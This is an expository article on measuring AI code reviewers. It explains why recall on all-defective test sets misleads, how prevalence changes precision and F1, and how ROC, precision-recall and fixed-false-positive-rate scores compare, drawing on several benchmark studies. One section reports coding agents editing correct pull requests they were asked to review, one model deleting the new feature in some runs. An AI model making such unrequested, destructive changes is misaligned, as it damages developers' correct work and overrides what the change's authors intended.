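More surprisingly, Reflexion raised recall but sharply lowered usefulness in the first version, a trade-off that Pereira and colleagues presented as their main finding. In the second version, it raised both for every model. The choice of judges cannot explain the reversal, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 was a judge in both versions. By its ratings, Reflexion lowered GPT-5.2's usefulness rate from 83.6% to 66.1% in the first version and raised it from 81.7% to 89.5% in the second. Different instructions to the models or to the judge may be responsible.

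The usefulness rate is sensitive to such instructions. The second version had the three judges classify the same GPT-5.2 comments under balanced, strict and lenient prompts. For the single-pass reviews, usefulness ranged from 15.4% to 99.1%, while the detection rate stayed between 21.8% and 31.0%. Under the balanced prompt, which produced the headline figures, judges were to choose "noise" only for comments that seemed really annoying or unhelpful.

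Subject to that caution, the judges found 78.0% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful on average (between 58% and 98%, depending on the judge), but it detected only 8.1% of the known defects. A buyer who saw only the first figure would think it better than GPT-5-mini with Reflexion, which had 72.6% useful comments but detected four times as many defects. Pereira and colleagues conclude that usefulness alone is misleading. They recommend using such reviewers to assist people and not to decide what gets merged, because the best systems detected only about a third of the known defects. The one-third figure applies only to the models tested, and the OpenAI models among them were all older than GPT-5.4, which was one of the three judges.

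Neither version shows how the systems handle a clean pull request. Both prompts in the second version allow an empty review when there is nothing to report, but on this test set an empty review is always a miss. The Reflexion prompt also includes an instruction to keep doubtful issues and the advice that reporting a potential bug is better than missing a real one. Because every pull request in the test set has a defect, that advice can raise the detection rate, while any false alarms it would cause on clean pull requests go unmeasured. If GPT-5.2 writes seven or eight comments on clean pull requests too, a developer can infer almost nothing from the presence of comments about whether her code is defective.

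### How far does the case for known defects go?

It makes sense to build tests around known defects because people and models can judge fairly reliably whether a review mentions a particular bug. In OpenAI's study, contractors agreed more on this question than on whether a critique was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues note that without a known bug to refer to, raters may be swayed by style, struggle to check obscure claims, and overlook important faults that the critique also missed. Similarly, the CR-Bench judges' verdicts produced fairly stable detection rates but very unstable usefulness rates.

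Using known defects also saves work, because many natural items have no severe fault. At a prevalence of 2%, a tester would need about 8,700 pull requests to obtain 174 defective ones, and would have to find the defects before testing the reviewer. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 20. If the reviewer caught 16 of them, its recall would be 80%, with a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points either way. With 174 defects, the margin would be about 6 points. Recall concerns only defective items, so selecting them does not distort recall the way it distorts precision.

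These are reasons to include many defective items, but they do not justify leaving out clean ones. A tester can measure recall on defective items and the false-positive rate on clean ones without mixing the two in their natural proportions. The main obstacle is that clean items are harder to certify than defective ones, because an item in which nobody has found a bug may still have one. *RTLReviewBench* nevertheless recommends testing for both kinds of error on matched items.

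A defect with a firm label may still not be typical. CriticGPT's detected bugs were ones that a person had already noticed, while CR-Bench's had got past whoever reviewed the original pull request. Recall on CriticGPT's detected bugs probably overstates recall in ordinary work, and recall on CR-Bench may understate it. Inserted bugs can be unrepresentative too. OpenAI's contractors chose theirs partly for fooling a critic, whereas in *RTLReviewBench* artificial bugs made the models look better by hiding how often they missed real ones. McAleese and colleagues also found that CriticGPT had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs.

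The test that Trębacz and colleagues used had another limit. It measured their reviewer's recall on issues that people had already confirmed, so if the reviewer found something new when given more time to think, the test could not show whether the finding was correct.

A test set made only of defective items measures recall, which some publishers call a detection rate and Greptile, a company that sells a review tool, calls a "catch rate". A buyer also needs a second rate, the share of clean items that the reviewer flags. Suppose a reviewer flags a third of defective pull requests, and 2% of a team's pull requests are defective. If it also flags 1% of the clean ones, its precision is 40%. If it flags 10% of them, its precision is 6%. If it flags a third of them, its precision is 2%, no better than picking pull requests at random.

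## What does a half-defective, half-clean test set get right and wrong?

A tester can add one clean item for every defective one in an all-defective test set to make a balanced test set, and can then measure specificity. The example reviewer and the one that flags 80% of items at random have the same recall, but on 500 clean items the first would flag 50 and the second 400.

Precision, accuracy and F1 still depend on the share of defective items, so on a balanced set they describe performance on work where half the items are defective. They can even make the worse reviewer look better. Suppose reviewer A catches 90% of defects and flags 10% of clean items, while reviewer B catches 70% and flags 1%.

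| | A, balanced set | B, balanced set | A, 2% prevalence | B, 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90.0% | 98.6% | 15.5% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 84.5% | 90.0% | 98.4% |
| F1 | 90.0% | 81.9% | 26.5% | 63.9% |

A has higher accuracy and F1 than B on the balanced set, but lower accuracy and F1 at 2% prevalence. A team with 2% prevalence that knew only the balanced F1 scores would probably choose A, and would then find that five in six of A's flags were wrong.

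### SWR-Bench

*Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied the balanced design to whole pull requests. Its test set, SWR-Bench, has 1,000 pull requests from 12 open-source Python projects. In 500 of them, a human reviewer had suggested a change and the programmer had made it. In the other 500, no suggestion had led to a change. Of the requested changes, 31.8% concern how the software behaves. The rest concern documentation, layout or structure, so a "defective" pull request here is one that needed some change, not necessarily a bug fix.

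To find clean pull requests, Zeng and colleagues collected the projects' past pull requests and dropped those without review comments, those with very large changes and those whose commit history had been rewritten, which left 21,350. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, then read each one's discussion and code and listed the suggestions that the programmer had acted on. It did this three times, and a pull request stayed in only if the three lists agreed. If the lists were empty, the pull request was provisionally counted as clean.

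Zeng and colleagues used SZZ, an algorithm that traces a bug fix back to the change that introduced the bug, to remove pull requests with problems that human reviewers had overlooked and someone fixed later. They then resampled the clean pull requests to match the size of those that needed changes, because otherwise an AI reviewer could do well by objecting to long pull requests. The average clean pull request changes 6.9 files and adds 113 lines, compared with 6.3 files and 124 lines for those that needed changes. Five graduate students checked a random 2,000 of the roughly 3,500 pull requests that remained, with at least two students on each. From the verified ones, the researchers drew 500 that were clean and 500 that needed changes.

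Zeng and colleagues defend using equal numbers of defective and clean cases as vital for a robust test, particularly of the false-positive rate, since false alarms are a common complaint about automated review. They also departed from the natural distribution by discarding pull requests that had needed only trivial changes, so that serious and harder problems would be adequately represented. This raised the share of changes to the software's behaviour from under 15% to 31.8%.

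These are good reasons for a test of recall and specificity. But the selection also affects which clean pull requests are in the test. Every clean pull request in SWR-Bench had attracted review comments, and as a group they are about as large as the ones that needed changes. Ordinary clean pull requests may be smaller and less contentious. If so, an AI reviewer would probably raise fewer false alarms on them.

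The main comparison covered five review methods, each running on two or three language models. The best combination was PR-Review, an open-source tool, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 16.65% precision, 23.18% recall and an F1 of 19.38%. No other method reached 10% precision. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked whether each reported issue matched a requested change, and its results agreed with those of human experts about 90% of the time.

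A revised version of the study, accepted for publication in March 2026, contains higher scores. PR-Review with GPT-5 reached an F1 of 20.85%, with higher recall (35.93%) and lower precision (14.69%). Merging five Gemini 2.5 Pro reviews into one raised F1 to 23.84%. All of these models now have successors.

### The missing rate

Zeng and colleagues never report a false-positive rate for the clean pull requests, which is surprising given the argument for including them. They give precision, recall, F1 and the average number of issues a tool reported per pull request, all calculated over all 1,000 pull requests together. They conclude that high false-positive rates limit the tools, but they base this on the tools' low precision.

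A reader can recover part of the missing information. Zeng and colleagues report that PR-Review with Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 1,101 false positives in total, and they give its precision and recall separately for pull requests that needed one change, two changes and so on. These percentages imply 220 correct findings and 452 false positives on the pull requests that needed changes, so the other 649 false positives must have been on the clean ones.

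| | 500 that needed changes | 500 clean | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct findings | 220 | 0 | 220 |
| False findings | 452 | 649 | 1,101 |
| Findings per pull request | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Precision | 32.7% | 0% | 16.65% |

Including the clean pull requests roughly halved the headline precision, and a different number of them would have produced a different figure. The number of findings per pull request is more revealing. PR-Review reported almost as many problems in pull requests that needed no changes as in those that did, so a developer could hardly have used the number of findings to tell them apart.

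An average of 1.30 false findings per clean pull request doesn't give the false-positive rate. The rate was 100% if PR-Review reported one or two problems in every clean pull request, but 26% if it reported about five in each of 130 and none in the rest. To find the rate, Zeng and colleagues would only need to count the clean pull requests in which PR-Review reported at least one problem. With 500 clean pull requests, the margin of error would be at most about 4.4 percentage points.

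Some of the "false" findings may also have been sensible suggestions that no human reviewer made. Zeng and colleagues note that reviewers differ over optional improvements, such as whether another implementation would be better. They inspected 100 false positives about the software's behaviour and found that in 48% the tool had misread the surrounding code. In one case it warned that unpacking a variable might cause a crash, although code in the same commit made this safe. Another 17% treated a large modification as a risk in itself, 16% were too vague to act on, and 13% failed to account for the project's conventions. This suggests that few of these alarms were real bugs missing from the labels, but the inspection was designed to find the causes of errors, and it did not cover comments on style or structure.

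### Correct and buggy versions of the same program

Jin and Chen report both how often models accept buggy programs and how often they reject correct ones. Each buggy program is paired with a correct one written for the same task, so a model cannot do well by rejecting programs for difficult tasks. They asked five models whether each program met its requirement, using three prompts: one for a verdict alone, one for a verdict and a short explanation, and one for a verdict and, if the program failed, an explanation and a corrected version.

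These are the results on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks. "Rejected" is the share of correct programs the model rejected (its false-positive rate), and "missed" is the share of buggy programs it accepted.

| Model | Rejected, verdict only | Rejected, with explanation | Rejected, with explanation and fix | Missed, verdict only | Missed, with explanation | Missed, with explanation and fix |
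|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |

Every model rejected correct programs more often than it accepted buggy ones, usually by a wide margin. The gap was narrower for Mistral Small and Gemini when they had to explain their judgments. The lowest rejection rate for correct programs in the table is 23.2%. At that rate, even a reviewer that caught every bug would have a precision of only about 8% if 2% of programs were buggy.

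GPT-4o's results show how a balanced mix can hide the problem. Its precision on the HumanEval programs was 78.8% when it gave only a verdict. When it also had to explain and fix, precision fell to 57.7%, which still sounds useful. If only 2% of the programs were defective, the same error rates would give a precision of 7.1% and 2.7%. A program that GPT-4o rejected under the second prompt would then be hardly more likely to be buggy than one picked at random.

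The mix also affects how many false alarms a stricter prompt appears to add for each extra bug it catches. On MBPP, a larger set of short Python tasks, asking GPT-4o for explanations and fixes cut the number of bugs it missed from 19 to about zero, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. The stricter prompt therefore added about 14 false alarms for each extra bug caught. With 49 correct programs for every buggy one, as at 2% prevalence, it would add about 690.

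Requiring an explanation and a fix made all five models reject more correct programs on all three sets of tasks. Requiring only an explanation had mixed effects. On HumanEval, it made Mistral Small reject fewer correct programs but accept more than twice as many buggy ones. A prompt can therefore make a model stricter or more lenient without making it better at telling correct code from buggy code.

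Jin and Chen sorted the reasons that the models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In 48.2%, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an example that would show it. In 14.1%, it added a requirement that wasn't in the task. In 13.2%, it claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to", and in 11.7% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. A separate evaluation found 61 cases in which GPT-4o's verdict contradicted its explanation. In 93% of them, GPT-4o rejected a program that its explanation supported.

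They also tried to reduce false positives by testing the models' proposed fixes. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on the task's tests and on additional tests written by GPT-4o. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either made no difference or broke something. Averaged over the five models, the false-positive rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, though in most cases the models accepted a slightly larger number of buggy programs. This result is probably optimistic for ordinary code, because the benchmark supplies tests that correct programs should pass, and many projects have no comparable tests for a new change. If 2% of programs were defective, a false-positive rate of 16.3% would still limit precision to about 11% at most.

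These rates may not apply directly to pull requests. The programs are small, self-contained Python functions, while a pull request may depend on thousands of lines elsewhere in a project. Jin and Chen assume that the reference solutions are correct. They acknowledge that a requirement can have more than one plausible reading, so some of the "false" rejections may be defensible. All five models now have successors.

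### Agents that altered correct changes

An AI system that can edit code may act on its false alarms. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) gave coding agents 30 pull requests, 25 with planted defects and five correct. The agents had to review each change against the project's conventions, fix any problems it introduced and commit the result. Three Anthropic models each worked on every pull request five times, so each model had 25 runs on correct changes.

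| Model, working alone | Left the code as it was | Edited the code | Deleted the new feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 | 20 | 5 |

Haiku altered the code in 64% of its runs, and the two larger models altered it in every run. Fable, the largest, changed an average of 22 lines. An agent that edits every correct change has, in effect, a specificity of zero, so a developer cannot tell from an edit whether there was a defect. However, unnecessary edits are not always harmful, and Wynter counted them without judging whether each made the code worse.

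The instruction to "review and fix any problems" may have encouraged the edits, because, Wynter suggests, the agents took it as a sign that there were problems. In another part of the experiment, the agents were told to fix the findings of CodeAssure, a commercial checker. CodeAssure reported no problems in the correct changes, and the agents left them alone in all 75 runs. Wynter, who is affiliated with the company that makes CodeAssure, notes that this comparison cannot separate the effect of the findings from that of the instruction. When agents received comments from GitHub Copilot's code review instead, Haiku and Sonnet each edited the correct changes in 12 of 15 runs.

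The number of runs makes this evidence look stronger than it is, because all 25 runs per model came from the same five pull requests. If something about one of them invites edits, it is likely to do so in all five runs. Statisticians express this with an effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of runs, m is the number of runs per pull request, and ρ is the correlation between runs on the same pull request. If ρ is 0, the 25 runs count as 25 independent observations. If ρ is 0.5, they count as about eight, and if ρ is 1, they count as five.

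If a model altered the code every time, the lower end of a 95% interval for its true rate would be 86% with 25 independent runs, but only 48% with five independent observations. Wynter makes the same point about the defective pull requests and uses the pull request, not the run, as the unit for the main statistical tests. The clean-control results have no intervals. They are good evidence that recent agents can make many unnecessary edits, but they don't show how often agents would do so across ordinary pull requests.

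### How many clean items does a test need?

Small samples are a particular problem for the false-positive rate, because at low prevalence a small error in that rate can change precision a lot. Suppose a reviewer has a recall of 80% and raises one false alarm on 50 clean items. Its estimated false-positive rate is 2%, which gives a precision of 45% at 2% prevalence. But the 95% interval for the rate, by the standard exact method, runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%, so precision could be anything from about 97% down to 13%.

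More clean items narrow the range:

| Clean items | False alarms | 95% interval for the false-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence and 80% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.05% to 10.6% | 97% to 13% |
| 500 | 10 | 1.0% to 3.6% | 63% to 31% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 1.6% to 2.4% | 50% to 40% |

These ranges assume that recall is exactly 80%, but uncertainty about recall affects precision much less than uncertainty about the false-positive rate does. If the reviewer caught 40 of 50 defective items, the 95% interval for its recall would be about 66% to 90%. With the false-positive rate at 2%, precision would vary only from 40% to 48% across that interval.

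A perfect record on the clean items does not prove that the false-positive rate is zero either. If the true rate is f, the probability of no false alarms on n clean items is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives f ≈ 3/n, so a tester who sees no false alarms can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. The table shows how many clean items a reviewer would need to pass without a false alarm to support a given precision at 2% prevalence, again assuming 80% recall.

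| Precision claimed | Highest false-positive rate allowed | Clean items needed with no false alarms | Clean items needed with one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | about 180 | about 290 |
| 80% | 0.41% | about 730 | about 1,160 |
| 90% | 0.18% | about 1,650 | about 2,600 |

By this standard, even SWR-Bench is too small to support the stronger claims. If a reviewer with 80% recall raised no false alarms on the benchmark's 500 clean pull requests, the result would show only that its precision was at least 73% at 2% prevalence, assuming the clean pull requests were representative.

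If the aim is to predict precision, equal numbers are also an inefficient way to divide a test set. Precision depends on recall r and the false-positive rate f through their ratio, r/f. With D defective and C clean items, the sampling variance of the logarithm of this ratio is approximately

(1 − r) / (r × D) + (1 − f) / (f × C)

When r is 80% and f is 2%, this is 0.25/D + 49/C. For a fixed total number of items, the sum is smallest when the set has 14 clean items for every defective one. If f is 10% instead, the best ratio is six to one. Equal numbers are best only when r equals f, in which case the reviewer flags clean items as often as defective ones and its flags don't help tell them apart.

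The gain from a better ratio of defective to clean items is moderate. In a test set of 1,000 items, moving from 500 defective and 500 clean to 67 defective and 933 clean reduces the standard error of the logarithm by about a quarter. But it widens the margin of error on recall from about 3.5 percentage points to about 10, so a tester who wants to estimate both rates well may prefer a ratio in between.

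## Which scores and curves hold up when the share of defects changes?

In a new example, reviewer A has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%, and reviewer B has a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 2%. On a balanced test set, A has the higher F1, 0.86 against 0.74. When only 5% of items are defective, F1 falls to 0.32 for A and 0.61 for B. The ranking reverses, as it did for the pair in the previous section.

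Writing F1 in terms of recall r, the false-positive rate f and prevalence π shows why:

F1 = 2rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π) + π)

False alarms affect F1 only through the term f(1 − π) in its denominator. On the balanced set this term is 0.10 for A and 0.01 for B. Both values are small compared with the other terms, so A scores higher because of its higher recall. At 5% prevalence the term is 0.19 for A, twice the sum of the other two, but only 0.019 for B. The two F1 scores are equal at a prevalence of about 25%, and B's is higher below that.

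The same three quantities give the other common scores. In this table q is the share of all items that the reviewer flags, rπ + f(1 − π).

| Score | Formula | Does prevalence change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | rπ + (1 − f)(1 − π) | Yes, unless recall equals specificity |
| Balanced accuracy | (r + 1 − f) / 2 | No |
| Youden's index | r − f | No |
| Positive likelihood ratio | r / f | No |
| Negative likelihood ratio | (1 − r) / (1 − f) | No |
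| Matthews correlation | (r − f) × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q))) | Yes |
| F-beta, including F1 | (1 + β²)rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π) + β²π) | Yes |

"No" means that the score stays the same as long as r and f do.

| Score | A, 50% defective | B, 50% defective | A, 5% defective | B, 5% defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.0% | 79.0% | 80.5% | 96.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85.0% | 79.0% | 85.0% | 79.0% |
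| Youden's index | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 4.5 | 30 | 4.5 | 30 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| F2 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| F0.5 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

### Scores that change with prevalence

Accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, weighted by the shares of positives and negatives, so it changes with the mix unless recall and specificity are equal. In an example from Saito and Rehmsmeier, both are 60%, and accuracy stays at 0.6 when the share of positives falls from 50% to 25%. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tested models on vulnerable functions only, and points out that accuracy then equals recall.

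The F1 of a useless reviewer also depends on the share of defects. A reviewer that flags everything has an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of defects. *AEGIS* (2026) notes that this is 0.67 on a balanced set of vulnerable and repaired functions, despite a false-positive rate of 100%. At 5% prevalence it is less than 0.10. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore worse than flagging everything on the balanced set but respectable at 5% prevalence.

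Changing β shifts the prevalence at which the ranking reverses, but the ranking still reverses. On F2, A leads until prevalence falls to about 8%, while on F0.5, B already leads on the balanced set.

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary statistical correlation between the reviewer's verdicts and the labels, both coded as 0 or 1. Unlike F1, it gives credit for clean items that the reviewer passes. *CLEAR* (2026) uses it to score how well a system names the type of a vulnerability, and describes it as a balanced metric that remains informative when some labels are much rarer than others. That description is reasonable, but the coefficient still changes with the share of defects. A's coefficient halves between the two mixes, and the ranking reverses here too.

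### Scores that do not change with prevalence

Balanced accuracy is (1 + Youden's index) / 2, so the two contain the same information. Both are higher for A at every prevalence. The positive likelihood ratio is equally stable, but it is higher for B. A flag from B multiplies the odds of a defect by 30, compared with 4.5 for A. A's approvals are stronger evidence than B's, because they divide the odds by 8 rather than about 2.5.

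A stable score can still be the wrong one for choosing a reviewer. Youden's index gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of the false-positive rate. At 5% prevalence there are 19 clean items for every defective one, so equal weighting means accepting 19 false alarms to catch one more defect. Per 1,000 items, A catches 45 defects with 190 false alarms, and B catches 30 with 19. Choosing A therefore means accepting about 11 extra false alarms for each extra defect caught. A team checking for security holes might accept that, but a team reviewing an internal dashboard probably would not.

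### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

Some reviewers give each item a score for how likely it is to be defective. A team can pick a threshold and flag every item that scores above it. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually adds false alarms, so one reviewer has many pairs of r and f.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. Recall is calculated only from defective items and the false-positive rate only from clean ones, so the curve does not depend on the share of defects. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen defective item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones.

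A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and it does depend on the mix. A reviewer with no skill flags defective and clean items equally often, so r equals f. Put this into the precision formula and r cancels:

precision = rπ / (rπ + r(1 − π)) = π

The no-skill line is therefore horizontal at a height equal to the prevalence, π, and the area under it is also π, which is 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.02 when prevalence is 2%. An area of 0.4 would be worse than guessing on the balanced set but twenty times the no-skill area at 2% prevalence, so areas from test sets with different prevalences cannot be compared directly.

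*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) uses a dataset of 224,533 functions, of which 6,062, or 2.7%, are vulnerable. Random guessing had an area of 2.33%. The best result, 13.8%, came from a simple classifier that used 23 measurements, such as the number of local variables. That is about six times the result for guessing, though it looks low on its own. Specially trained language models did no better. GPT-4o, which was prompted without such training and has since been succeeded by several generations of models, had 2.50%, almost the same as guessing.

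### Is the precision-recall curve better when defects are rare?

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that precision-recall curves are more informative than ROC curves when the classes are imbalanced. They simulated classifiers on 1,000 positives with either 1,000 or 10,000 negatives, and the ROC curves were the same for both sets. At one point on the curve, a classifier found 500 positives, with 160 false positives in the balanced set and 1,600 in the imbalanced one. Precision dropped from about 75% to about 25%, but only the precision-recall curve showed the drop.

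They also compared two simulated classifiers with the same ROC area of 0.8. One placed more true positives among its highest scores, which is useful if people have time to check only the top of the list. This classifier did better on the precision-recall curve. In a re-analysis of programs that search for a type of gene, with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates, RNAmicro had the best ROC area (0.886, against 0.772 for MiRFinder), but MiRFinder had the best precision-recall area (0.106, against 0.054 for RNAmicro).

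McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, dispute the general rule that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better measure when positives are rare. Their argument starts from two formulas. Set the threshold t at the score of each defective item in turn, and let f(t) and q(t) be the false-positive rate and the share of items flagged at that threshold. Then

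ROC area = 1 − average of f(t)

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of f(t) / q(t)

The difference is the division by q(t). At a high threshold the reviewer flags few items, so q(t) is small and a given false-positive rate gets more weight. The ROC area weights false positives equally at every threshold.

Suppose a reviewer ranks 100 items from most to least suspicious, and the only two defective ones come 2nd and 50th. The ROC area is 0.750. Precision is 1/2 at the first defect and 2/50 at the second, so the precision-recall area, calculated as their average, is 0.27. Swapping either defective item with the clean item just above it corrects one mistake and raises the ROC area to 0.755. Moving the first defect from 2nd to 1st place raises the precision-recall area to 0.52, whereas moving the other from 50th to 49th leaves it at 0.27.

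McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the ROC area and the precision-recall area should depend on which mistakes matter, not on rarity alone. They recommend the ROC area for comparing models with no particular use in mind, and where missed positives do serious harm, as in early cancer screening. They recommend the precision-recall area where false positives are costly and people follow up only the top candidates, as in choosing molecules for expensive drug trials. They found 424 papers claiming that the precision-recall area is generally better when positives are rare, 167 of them without a citation.

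McDermott and colleagues also prove that the area under the precision-recall curve can favour improvements in groups where positives are common. For code review, this suggests that a team tuning a reviewer by this measure on a mixture of projects could improve it mainly on the buggiest ones. The proof assumes that the model's scores are accurate probabilities for the low-prevalence group, which they acknowledge is restrictive. In their tests on real data, the effect was mixed when the groups had similar prevalence.

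The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Both find that the area under the precision-recall curve favors models that rank the top of the list well. McDermott and colleagues object to using the area as a default for choosing models, but accept that the curve can be a good way to show a model's performance to people who will deploy it. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a reader can easily overlook what a false-positive rate of 16% means when clean items are ten times as common as defective ones.

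For AI reviewers, the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves both average over settings that nobody would use. At 2% prevalence, any setting with a false-positive rate above 20% has a precision of at most about 9%, yet these settings cover four-fifths of the width of a ROC plot. The precision-recall area gives more weight to the useful settings, but a team still has to run its reviewer at a single setting.

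### Precision at a reference prevalence

Precision from one test set can be converted to another mix. Siblini and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, do this by reweighting the false positives. If the test set has prevalence π and the reader wants precision at a reference prevalence π₀, then

calibrated precision = TP / (TP + w × FP), where w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. On a set of 500 defective and 500 clean items, A has 450 true positives and 100 false ones, and B has 300 and 10. For a reference prevalence of 5%, w is 19. Calibrated precision is 450 / (450 + 1,900), or 19%, for A and 300 / (300 + 190), or 61%, for B. This calculation is Bayes' theorem with counts in place of rates. Using calibrated precision in the F1 formula gives a calibrated F1. Recalculating every point on a precision-recall curve gives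 the curve for the new mix.

An older method deleted positive or negative items at random until the test set had the desired mix, and averaged the results over many repetitions. Siblini and colleagues compared it with the formula on credit-card data in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. The two gave nearly the same results, and the formula needed no repetitions.

The choice of π₀ can change which model scores higher, as it does for A and B. On four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, Siblini and colleagues found that calibrating scores to 50% gave model rankings closer to those from the ROC area than to those from the original scores. Before deploying a model, they suggest setting π₀ to the lowest expected prevalence, which gives the worst case. The method needs a test set with clean items and, like the precision formula, assumes that r and f stay the same in the new setting.

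### PrimeVul and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Another option is to fix the false-positive rate at a tolerable level and report how many defects the reviewer misses at that rate. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* for PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions. Its test set has 695 functions with security vulnerabilities and 25,216 without.

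With that mix, a program that flagged nothing would be 97.3% accurate. All five models that Ding and colleagues trained and tested on PrimeVul were less accurate, at between 96.7% and 97.0%. The researchers also objected to F1, arguing that it combines missed vulnerabilities and false alarms into one penalty and so hides how a tool trades one against the other.

The Vulnerability Detection Score is the share of vulnerable functions a model misses when its false-positive rate is at most 0.5%, so lower is better. To calculate it, testers lower the threshold until the model flags 126 of the 25,216 benign functions, then count the vulnerable functions still below the threshold. On BigVul, an older dataset with many wrong labels, CodeBERT had an F1 of 63% but missed 82% of vulnerabilities at this false-positive limit. On PrimeVul, the five models missed between 89% and 92%.

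The score also showed that one apparent improvement was mostly a change in how readily the model flagged code. A different training method raised the F1 of UniXcoder, another of the models, from 21.4% to 24.5%, but its Vulnerability Detection Score got slightly worse, rising from 89.2% to 90.5%. These were small or early models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and their results are now of historical interest.

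Prevalence does not change the score, but it does change the precision a developer gets at a false positive rate of 0.5%. CodeBERT caught about 78 vulnerable functions on PrimeVul, so with 126 false alarms its precision would be 38%. If 1% of functions were vulnerable, its precision at the same setting would be 18%. A team should therefore choose the limit based on its own prevalence and the precision it needs. Ding and colleagues allow for this by making the limit adjustable.

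Later researchers adopted the score. *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024) recommends it as closer to practical needs than accuracy or F1. *Learning to Focus* (2025) describes a method that picks out the relevant parts of a function before a model examines it, and reports that this reduced the share missed by CodeT5 from 91% to 69%. It reports an even lower share for CodeBERT, 53%, but this conflicts with another result for the same model, a recall of 33% at a precision of 53%. That setting already flags slightly more than 0.5% of the benign functions, and a stricter threshold cannot raise recall, so the share missed should be at least 67%.

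Researchers have mostly not run this test on chat models. Ding and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only on pairs of a vulnerable function and its repaired version, to save money. *Learning to Focus* did the same with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. The main score for pairs is the share in which the model gets both functions right. GPT-4, asked to reason step by step, got both right in 12.9% of pairs, compared with 22.7% for random guessing.

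That comparison understates GPT-4's skill a little, because a model that tends to give both functions the same verdict will score badly even if it has some skill. *AEGIS* also reports the share of pairs the model gets right minus the share it gets the wrong way round. This difference equals Youden's index, r − f, because pairs in which the model flags both functions add equally to r and f and cancel out. GPT-4's index was 12.9% − 8.3%, or about 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4, so it did barely better than guessing.

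More recent studies often report the false-positive rate at whatever setting the model uses. *VulTriage* (2026) reports a recall of 81% and a false-positive rate of 54% for its own system on PrimeVul pairs. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested 526 PrimeVul functions and found false-positive rates of 28.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 60% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31.5% for VulnLens, a trained classifier that reads explanations written by GPT-5.4. All these rates are more than 50 times the limit that Ding and colleagues set. Repaired functions closely resemble vulnerable ones, so the rates on pairs may be higher than on ordinary code. But at 2% prevalence, even the lowest of them, 28.5%, would limit precision to 7%.

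The same study shows why a low false-positive rate should be reported with recall. Semgrep, a rule-based scanner, had no false positives and 100% precision, but its recall was 0.4%, which means it flagged about one function in the test set.

### Drawing a curve for a reviewer that writes text

Saito and Rehmsmeier note that ROC and precision-recall curves require scores, but most AI reviewers write comments instead. One run of such a reviewer gives one point. To get a curve, a tester has to vary how readily the reviewer objects, and measure recall and the false-positive rate at each setting.

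The instructions are the easiest thing to vary. A tester could write a series of prompts, from "report only defects that you can demonstrate" to "report anything suspicious". Jin and Chen's three prompts for GPT-4o give three points on HumanEval. The length modifier that OpenAI used with CriticGPT is a similar control. Unlike a stricter threshold, a stricter prompt can lead the reviewer to flag an item that it passed under a more lenient one, so the points need not form a smooth curve.

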